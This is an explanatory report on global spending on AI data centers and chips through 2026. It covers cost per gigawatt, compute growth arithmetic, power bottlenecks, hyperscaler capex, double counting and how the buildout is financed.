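# Worldwide investment in AI computing capacity: its size, its bottlenecks and what it could achieve by 2030

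## How investment becomes computing power

AI computing capacity consists of the specialized processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, and the memory, networks, buildings and electricity that keep those processors working. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia is their dominant designer. Demand jumped after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. By 2026 worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI.

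Most of this money counts as capital expenditure, or capex: spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Some companies include finance leases (long rentals that work much like buying on credit) in their capex and others do not, so their totals may not be directly comparable.

### From the investor to the AI system

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that build data centers on a global scale. These are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They can pay for much of the equipment with profits from their existing businesses. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which mainly rent out AI chips, have no such profits and usually borrow. Lenders want them to have a customer first. A Nebius executive said in a sponsored panel write-up published by The Information that Meta has promised to buy any GPU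 time Nebius fails to sell elsewhere, so Nebius can borrow on the strength of Meta's credit. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, often own little of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, mostly rent it from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

Filling the buyer's order takes several industries. Nvidia designs the processor, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its silicon dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory into one chip.

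Chips go into servers, which go into racks. The main rack in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors (CPUs), wired so closely that they behave like one large GPU. Forty racks make up what Nvidia calls a pod. Only 16 of them are these GPU racks, with 1,152 GPUs in total; the other 24 hold CPUs, storage, networking and a separate type of chip for answering queries quickly.

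These racks need an unusual building. An ordinary data center supplies perhaps 10 kilowatts to a rack, whereas a rack of Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Blackwell, draws over 100, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and use large chillers to expel the heat outdoors. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both.

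Once a data center is running, its users divide its computing power among three kinds of work. Training compute produces a model for release, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models for customers. The split is uncertain. A Goldman Sachs analyst on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) cited the company's earlier estimate that inference accounted for roughly 40% of its shipments, but the same GPU can do all three jobs, and its owner can change the split after buying it. Only part of the world's capacity goes to the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served other cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

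### Units of capacity

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. Peak speed is a rough guide to performance, since real workloads also depend on memory and networking.

The compute stock is all the computing power that exists, or that one owner has, at a given date. It differs from the amount added in a year or the amount sold. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

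That delay is the last part of the lead time, which runs from the decision to invest until the capacity is in use. Construction usually takes longer than installation. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

The industry now states the size of data centers in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the demand of a million American homes. The figure can refer to the power drawn by the GPUs, the servers, all the computing equipment or the whole site, so a cost per gigawatt is ambiguous unless the person quoting it specifies which, and many don't. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of a Blackwell site, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical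 losses multiply it by a further 1.4 at peak. The whole site therefore draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, which means that the GPUs in a site with a one-gigawatt supply get about 0.41 gigawatts.

### What one gigawatt costs

The brokerage Bernstein has estimated the cost of a one-gigawatt data center for two successive chip generations. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives the estimate for Blackwell: $35 billion, or $5.9 million for each rack and its share of the site. That implies about 5,900 racks and some 427,000 GPUs. 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, reported the 2026 estimate for Vera Rubin in the Taiwanese financial press: $47 billion for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, plus the site. (Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* credits identical numbers to Foxconn,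 which assembles servers, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.)

The table converts Bernstein's percentages and rack prices into billions of dollars per gigawatt, rounded to the nearest half-billion, so the columns may not add up exactly.

| Part of the cost | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, their memory, and storage | 14 | 25.5 |
| Networking | 4.5 | 4.5 |
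| CPUs and other rack equipment | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Land, building, power and cooling | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 47 |

Nearly all of the increase is in the chips and their memory. The site costs the same for either generation. At the Blackwell site, generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total budget, transformers 5%, and backup power supplies 4%. The chip bill includes Nvidia's gross profit, which Bernstein estimates at about 29% of total spending on the data center, or some $10 billion per gigawatt. A buyer using custom chips from a supplier with lower margins would save about 19% of the total.

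Other published figures range from $25 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and one forecast goes to $100 billion. They differ partly because some count only the power used by servers and others count the power used by the whole facility. Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware and $14 billion is everything else. For the same sites, it gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Bernstein must be using total facility power, because the 3,557 racks in its gigawatt, at the 220 kilowatts it assumes for each, draw only 0.78 gigawatts. Its $47 billion for Vera Rubin should therefore be compared with Epoch's $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, not the $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

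S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives the lowest range, $25-30 billion. The estimate dates from September 2025, before Vera Rubin shipped, and applies to a data center built for inference. It excludes custom chips, which S&P Global says tend to cost more up front than GPUs. The range is reasonable for a modest Blackwell-era site, but not for anything a company orders now.

The high figures come from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he said a gigawatt costs $50-60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Bernstein suspected that he was referring to later chip generations, and Nvidia's later figures support this. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40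 billion for Vera Rubin. Huang's $35 billion is closer to the Vera Rubin figure than to the one for Blackwell, the generation on sale when he spoke. Adding $15 billion for the site to the $40 billion for Vera Rubin gives $55 billion, which is within his range.

These are Nvidia's figures for a market it sells into, though, and they have changed over time. In November 2025 Huang put Nvidia's part at $20-25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Blackwell, both higher than management's figures nine months later. In June 2026 he said that a gigawatt cost $50-60 billion and would soon cost $80-100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). By October he was back to $50 billion, which according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* covers land, power, the building shell, computing, networking, storage and cooling.

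A gigawatt of whole-site power probably costs $30-35 billion with Blackwell chips and $47-55 billion with Vera Rubin, though memory prices could push the Vera Rubin range higher.

The yearly cost of computing capacity, unlike its purchase price, depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. That rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

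### From spending growth to computing growth

Computing power can get cheaper even as the price per gigawatt rises. A Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the peak speed of a Blackwell rack on the measure Bernstein uses. Fewer Vera Rubin racks fit into a gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt site has about 2.1 times the computing power, for 1.34 times the money. Computing power per dollar, or price-performance, therefore rises by a factor of about 1.56.

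The amount of computing power that buyers add in a year is the money they spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. The growth of the one is then the product of the growth of the other two:

growth in computing power added per year = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Both terms on the right are multiples of the previous year's level. Hyperscaler capex has been growing by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Buyers therefore add about 2.2 times as much computing power as they did the year before (1.70 × 1.30 = 2.21).

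The 30% is a historical average, but Bernstein's two estimates are compatible with it. A 1.56-fold gain per generation comes to about 35% a year if generations are a year and a half apart, or 25% if they are two years apart. The calculation fits 2025 less well, when hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% and newly installed computing power by 2.7 times. The most likely explanation is that hyperscaler capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI. It includes spending on other things and omits other buyers, and the share going to AI chips has probably been rising. Epoch allows for this by translating 70% spending growth into a range, "2-3×".

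The formula describes the computing power added each year, while the total stock grows at a different rate. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so roughly 13 million were added that year. If additions grow by a factor of 2.2 the next year, they will reach about 29 million and bring the stock to 49 million, 2.5 times its previous level. If spending does not grow, better chips alone would still raise additions to about 17 million, and the stock would nearly double. Both projections ignore old chips going out of service.

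### Bottlenecks

The arithmetic so far holds only if money can buy every input in the right proportion, which it often cannot. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output. Spending more on the other inputs doesn't raise output until that shortage eases.

Suppose a company owns enough chips to use 1.5 gigawatts but has powered buildings for only one gigawatt. It can run only one gigawatt of chips, and buying more won't change that. At Bernstein's Blackwell prices, the idle half-gigawatt of computing equipment cost about $10 billion, and over a six-year life it loses about $1.7 billion of value a year.

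Microsoft was in roughly this position in late 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's problem was power rather than a surplus of computing, and that he could have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Tom's Hardware reported. He lacked "warm shells", as TechRadar quotes him, which are buildings with power and cooling already in place. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt running around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $1.3 billion a year, and Epoch's lower price and utilization imply about $0.6 billion. A lack of power can still hold up everything else, because a company can't get a grid connection next month by offering to pay double for electricity.

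The bottleneck also changes over time, and different companies can face different bottlenecks at once. In August 2026 Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double the following year, but it expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. The headline for The Information's panel of neocloud executives identified capital as the real constraint, though one of the executives called it more a problem of timing, since customers arrive faster than anyone can build. Their companies rely on borrowed money, so their constraint may not apply to Microsoft. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed among Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle even for a frontier lab.

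Rental prices show that working capacity is scarce, whatever the cause. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of old Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Such shortages affect the growth formula through price-performance. When buyers compete for a fixed supply of memory or chips, part of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more equipment. If price rises cancelled a full year of improvement in the chips, 70% more spending would buy 70% more computing power, rather than the 120% more that the formula gives at the historical rate of improvement.

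## How much is being spent, and by whom

Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, account for most of the world's spending on AI computing capacity. In October 2026, they expected their capital expenditure for the year to total $720-740 billion, about three times what they spent in 2024. Any estimate of worldwide spending has to start with them because the other buyers are smaller and usually publish less.

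### The four largest buyers

The table gives capex in billions of dollars, on each company's own definition.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January-September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.7 | 128.3 | 172.3 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 132.0 | 195-205 |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 118.0 | 118.1 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 85.8 | 135-145 |
| Total | 245.0 | 409.9 | 508.2 | 720-740 |

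Amazon's row is calculated from its cash flows. Its capex is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, which is the cash left after capex. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the year to September, so it spent $210.7 billion. Amazon's 2025 results and the nine-month figure in CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) imply that about $38 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

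The four companies' capex grew by 67% in 2025, and their guidance implies growth of 76-81% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected from the 70% trend that these four and Oracle would together spend $770 billion in 2026. Companies and analysts expected less at the time, but the companies have since raised their plans, and the five are now roughly on the trend or slightly above it.

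Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so it doesn't fit the table well. Its capital spending was about $11 billion in the 12 months to November 2024 and $35 billion in the 12 months to November 2025. In December 2025 it forecast about $50 billion for the fiscal year ending in May 2026. The company now expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site udn. It plans to add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, which would bring its total to more than ten by the end of fiscal 2028.

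For three of the four larger companies, the guidance implies very high spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet needs to spend $63-73 billion to reach its range, after $51 billion in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Meta needs to spend $49-59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion. Amazon, by contrast, has only $48 billion left before it reaches $220 billion, after spending nearly $79 billion in the third quarter (a figure that includes some leases). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the $220 billion figure in late October, so Amazon must either cut its spending sharply or exceed that figure. Exceeding it seems more likely, since the company plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

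Alphabet and Microsoft also expect increases in 2027, but neither has given a dollar figure. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as expecting capex to "increase significantly", with details to come alongside the fourth-quarter results. Some reports say that Alphabet has forecast more than $300 billion, but her quoted words don't support that figure. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. That would require growth of about 37%, roughly half the current rate.

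### What the headline figures count

On Microsoft's October earnings call, the finance chief, Amy Hood, said that capex would exceed $50 billion in the December quarter and should therefore be about $170 billion "for the calendar year". That has to mean calendar 2026, because capex through September was $118.1 billion and the December quarter would add about $52 billion. udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) wrongly gives the $170 billion as the forecast for the fiscal year ending in June 2027 and, further down, for calendar 2027. The fiscal-year total would have to be much higher, because the first two quarters alone add up to more than $95 billion and Hood expects the next two to be bigger.

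An accounting change also led Microsoft to lower its 2026 capex guidance in July, to about $175 billion, though it did not plan to build any less. The company had extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25 (Microsoft, 2026). Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life generally counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex, while one that covers a smaller part is an operating lease, which it leaves out. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same contract can drop out of capex. Microsoft cut its guidance again in October, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers of computing capacity were delivering late.

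These differences in definition affect the quarterly totals as well.

| Company | Capex, July-September 2026 ($ billion) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | Purchases and finance leases, as Fitzgerald counts them |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | Purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | Equipment received, plus the full value of new finance leases |
| Meta | 34.9 | Purchases, plus repayments of principal on finance leases |
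| Total | 210.2 | |

The total is 84% higher than a year earlier. Alphabet's figure matches the one in *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (ABC Color, 2026), Microsoft's matches the one in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026), and Meta's matches the company's own release (Meta, 2026). Press reports have also put the quarter's spending at $247 billion, which is $37 billion more than the four companies' own figures add up to. The difference presumably belongs to Oracle or other buyers.

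Fitzgerald's year-to-date total of over $515 billion is higher than the $508 billion in the first table because he includes Amazon's finance leases, while the table uses Amazon's net cash spending. This difference of 1-2% is too small to matter, but the gap between measures can be much larger for a single company. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment in the quarter were $39.4 billion, 13% below its stated capex.

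None of these figures measures AI spending alone. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 65%, and some of that bought conventional cloud servers. A company's total capex can also grow much more slowly than its spending on computing equipment. Microsoft's capex rose by only 30% over the year, but the share spent on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, rose from about half to about three-quarters, so spending on them grew from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion. Part of that increase paid for more expensive memory and storage, but Microsoft's purchases of computing equipment are still growing much faster than 30%.

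### A check from Nvidia's sales

Sellers' reported revenue is a partly independent check on these spending figures. NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $430 billion.

Nvidia's revenue isn't directly comparable with the four companies' capex, because the two only partly overlap. Nvidia also sells to Oracle, neoclouds, governments and, where export rules allow, Chinese and other foreign companies. The four companies also spend on custom chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and on land and buildings. Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month later than theirs, which distorts the comparison when its revenue is growing by 20% a quarter.

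Nvidia's revenue can still be converted into a rough estimate of total data center spending. Its estimates of revenue per gigawatt, combined with the site costs in the previous section, suggest that it receives about 70 cents of every dollar spent on a data center that uses its equipment. Revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter then corresponds to about $150 billion of spending on complete data centers, or $600 billion a year. The timing doesn't match exactly, since owners pay for buildings well before the chips arrive. The estimate also leaves out data centers built around Google's, Amazon's or other non-Nvidia chips. The worldwide total could therefore be well above $600 billion a year, but Nvidia's sales don't show by how much.

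### The other companies

Neoclouds are the next group of buyers. In February 2026, CoreWeave forecast capital spending of $30-35 billion for the year, and Nebius forecast $16-20 billion. The combined total of about $50 billion is large for companies of their size and matches what Oracle planned for its fiscal year.

Chinese companies also spend far less than the American leaders. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capex for 2026. Together, the two plans come to around $40 billion a year, which is less than Amazon spends in three months.

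SpaceX has been a significant buyer of AI computing capacity since it acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had raised $20 billion from investors a month earlier, partly to expand its Colossus data centers in Memphis, but the size of the funding round is a poor guide to spending in any given year.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the largest commitments, but mostly to rent computing power from the companies above. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These included $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud and $38 billion for Amazon's. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing through 2030, according to CNBC. That is a much more modest plan, though it isn't necessarily a cut of more than half, because the totals cover different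 periods. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and announced $50 billion of American data centers with Fluidstack.

A rough total for 2026 therefore looks like this, in billions of dollars:

| Buyers | Spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 730 |
| Oracle | 50 |
| CoreWeave and Nebius | 50 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | 40 |
| Total | 870 |

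The Oracle figure is probably too low, since the company expects spending to peak later. The total also omits SpaceX, Tencent, smaller neoclouds, and developers that build data centers to rent out. Other factors inflate the total. About a third of Amazon's capex, roughly $75 billion, is outside AWS, and some of the rest goes to ordinary cloud computing. Some of the neoclouds' equipment is counted twice because it also appears in their customers' capex. Allowing for all this, worldwide spending on AI capacity in 2026 is probably between $750 billion and $950 billion. This rough estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's description of a total approaching $1 trillion.

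### Governments and sovereign funds

Public programs have large headline figures, but most run for several years and cover much more than AI data centers. The dollar amounts below use approximate exchange rates from the time of each announcement.

| Program | Headline amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, InvestAI (February 2025) | €200 billion ($210 billion) | AI investment in general, mostly private; €20 billion is for very large computing sites |
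| South Korea, National Growth Fund (2025) | 150 trillion won ($105 billion) | Five years of public and private money for AI, chips, batteries, biotechnology and other industries |
| Japan, AI and chip plan (November 2024) | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | Public support through fiscal 2030, including chip factories |
| China, third national chip fund (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Investment in the semiconductor industry |
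| India, IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) | Five years of computing, data, training and startup support |

Only about a quarter of Europe's headline €200 billion was public money, and a tenth of the total was earmarked for very large computing sites. India's entire five-year program costs about as much as Alphabet spent every two days in the third quarter. China's chip fund buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers, so it should be counted as supply chain investment rather than data center spending.

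The Gulf states mostly act through investment companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX was an initial equity funder of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-center project announced in January 2025, alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which plans to build about six gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2034. Some of the Gulf money buys existing businesses, which does not by itself add computing power. In October 2025, for example, a group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers and its pipeline of projects.

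### Spent, contracted and announced

The largest published figures are usually the furthest from actual spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $508 billion on assets they have received or leased. The remaining $212-232 billion of their guidance is still only planned. They are likely to spend most of it because the year is nearly over, but plans for 2027 are easier to change. In July, Hood was asked what Microsoft would do if the industry overbuilt. She said it would slow its purchases if demand weakened, and pointed out that CPUs and GPUs, the largest part of its spending, have relatively short lead times.

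Contracts are firmer evidence of future spending than forecasts. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) describes the $1.08 trillion total as stretching past 2031. That is more than five years of capex at Alphabet's current rate. Some of it will never become capex, because it includes energy and the parts for TPU systems that Alphabet sells to other companies. The rest will appear in capex as suppliers deliver, so adding the $1.08 trillion to a forecast of Alphabet's capex for 2027-2031 would count those purchases twice.

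A cloud provider's order book records what customers have agreed to pay it. At the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had committed to pay it $677 billion, about 30% of which it expects to recognize as revenue within a year. These commitments are future revenue, not capex, though they may help pay for future capex. Customers can sign such contracts years before Microsoft installs the equipment.

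Announcements like Stargate's $500 billion are the weakest evidence of spending. They often combine several companies' money over many years, and they may include projects that don't yet have a site or a lender. Much of what Stargate does spend will also appear in Oracle's capital spending or OpenAI's payments for computing, so the $500 billion overlaps with both.

### Counting one dollar several times

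Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft a dollar for computing power, and Microsoft spends that dollar on a new data center with Nvidia equipment. At the 70% share estimated above, Nvidia receives 70 cents. Its gross margin in the October quarter was 75%, so about 18 of those cents cover the cost of the hardware, including what Nvidia pays TSMC for dies and packaging and the memory makers for HBM. Each company reports its own part accurately, but adding OpenAI's spending, Microsoft's capex, Nvidia's revenue and its suppliers' revenue gives $2.88 for a data center that cost one dollar.

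Hyperscalers differ in how much of their business comes from frontier labs. In the fiscal year to June 2026, nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. An analyst on the October call put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the latest quarter, which would be about $10 billion. The labs matter more to Microsoft's future revenue. Its outstanding customer commitments grew by 84% in the year to June, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI.

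The safest way to total the spending is to add up the capex of the companies that own the equipment, since each server has one owner and is counted only once. This excludes the labs' cloud bills and the revenue of chip designers and manufacturers. TSMC's capex is a separate investment in factories, so it can be included in a total for the whole supply chain but not in one for data centers.

Leases complicate even this method. When a neocloud buys GPUs and leases them to Microsoft, it records the purchase as capex, and Microsoft also records their full value as capex if the contract counts as a finance lease. Microsoft evidently does this, because it blamed its third-quarter shortfall on third-party computing capacity that arrived late. Its contract with Nebius alone is worth nearly $20 billion. Adding neocloud capex to Microsoft's therefore counts some equipment twice, but leaving the neoclouds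 out misses equipment they rent to customers on operating leases or keep for their own cloud services. Outsiders can't remove the overlap exactly without knowing the terms of each contract.

Capex figures can also understate spending, as they do for Meta's newest sites. Meta will own 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will lease them once they are ready in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80%, about $33 billion. That money won't appear in Meta's capex during construction, and it may not appear in any other hyperscaler's.

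Hyperscalers are now also each other's customers. Between its July and October results, Amazon signed new AWS agreements with Meta and Oracle, as well as with OpenAI and Nvidia. When Meta rents servers from AWS, Amazon records the hardware as capex and Meta records the rent as an operating expense. Adding the two companies' capex therefore counts the servers once, but including Meta's cloud bill would count them twice.

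### Compared with the economy

Epoch AI estimates that AI investment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier in the boom. That share has probably risen since, because the four companies spent over 50% more in the third quarter than in the first.

Dividing the leading companies' annual capex by US GDP gives a cruder measure, but one that allows comparisons with other industries in the past. The four companies spent the equivalent of 0.8% of US GDP in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Their guidance for 2026 comes to about 2.3%, if GDP is roughly $32 trillion. These percentages are higher than Epoch AI's because they include data centers in other countries, as well as Amazon's warehouses and satellites.

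During the internet boom, American telecommunications companies raised their capex to about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of GDP. Much of the fiber-optic cable they laid sat unused for years. The four companies' capex passed that share of GDP in 2025 and is now nearly twice the telecom peak. Even if a third of their 2026 capex had nothing to do with AI or went abroad, the rest would still exceed that peak.

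Investment in American railroads in the 19th century was larger relative to the economy. Estimates for peak years reach about 6% of GDP, although the figure is uncertain because historians have had to reconstruct the national accounts for that period. The four companies would have to spend about $1.9 trillion a year to reach 6% of today's GDP. The railroad boom ended in the financial panic of 1873. When an analyst asked in July about the risk of overbuilding, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that everyone was reading about 1873.

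## Where the money comes from, and how long it can last

For most of the AI boom, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. But in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital expenditure than their operations generated in cash. The industry now also relies on bonds, private loans, leases, guarantees from suppliers and new shares. These sources of funding differ in who loses money if customers want less computing power than the industry has built.

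### Who bears the loss

When a company builds data centers with its operating cash flow, its shareholders bear any loss. If Microsoft pays cash for a data center that then sits half empty, its profits fall, but it has no loan to repay on it and can spend less the next year.

A corporate bond is backed by the whole company, so Amazon's bondholders can count on its retail and advertising income even if its data centers disappoint. They lose interest or principal only if the company as a whole can't pay, though the market price of their bonds can fall long before that. In 2026, Amazon issued about $99 billion of bonds, Alphabet $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold some of this debt. Index funds have little choice about buying it, because they hold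 more of a company's bonds the more it borrows. According to *Hyperscaler bonds* (Hargreaves Lansdown, 2026), hyperscalers in September made up about 3% of American investment-grade indices, which cover bonds that rating agencies consider relatively safe.

Private credit funds, run by firms such as Apollo and Blackstone, lend directly instead of buying bonds on the public market. They often lend to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which owns the chips or the building and rents them out. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders have only those assets and whatever they can recover under the lease.

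Under a lease, the tenant bears the risk until the term ends, because it must pay whether or not it needs the capacity. After that, the risk passes to the owner, who has to find another use for the asset. In October 2026, SpaceX said that an Apollo affiliate would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments of about $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

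Supplier finance moves the risk back to the supplier. A chip company can invest in its customer, lend to it, or guarantee its debts. A guarantee costs the supplier little while the customer can pay its debts, but if the customer fails, the supplier has to pay just as it loses the customer's future orders.

New shares are the safest source of money for a company because they have no repayment date, but they leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* reported that Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion: $25 billion from common shares, $12.5 billion from preferred shares that convert into common ones, and up to $60 billion from gradual sales that it expects to begin in early 2027.

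Purchase commitments limit a company's choices much as debt does, although they bring in no money. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments equals about five and a half years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Meta has committed to spend about $825 billion, or more than six years of its operating cash flow on the same basis. If demand fails, these companies will still owe much of that money, and their shareholders will bear the loss unless suppliers agree to renegotiate.

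### When capex overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the combined free cash flow of five hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026 if recent trends continued. Epoch took quarterly operating cash flow and cash capex from the companies' financial filings and fitted an exponential trend to each from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. Epoch excluded new finance leases from capex in this estimate because signing one uses little cash.

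The crossover date is approximate. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves it to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. The third-quarter results nevertheless agree with the projection.

| Company | Epoch AI's projected crossover | Free cash flow, July-September 2026 ($ billion) |
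|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | -33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | -9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | -2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |
| Total | | -26.1 |

Oracle isn't in the table because its quarters end at different times, but Epoch found that its free cash flow had already turned negative, so including it would probably make the total worse. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's a year earlier. Alphabet had some unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of inventory for the TPU systems it sells, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Without the fine, Alphabet's free cash flow would still have been about minus $4 billion.

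Over the 12 months to September, however, the four companies' free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They also remain profitable, because capex reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. Meta has $82 billion in cash and securities, and Phillips (2026) sees no sign that its bank account is getting dangerously low (*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

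The gap should widen in 2027. Brill expects hyperscaler free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion that year and to turn positive by 2029. Bank of America estimates minus $163 billion on capex of $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24 (2026). Both forecasts depend on capex growth slowing. If the four companies' capex and operating cash flow instead kept growing at Epoch's rates from their third-quarter levels, the companies would need about $450 billion in outside funding in 2027.

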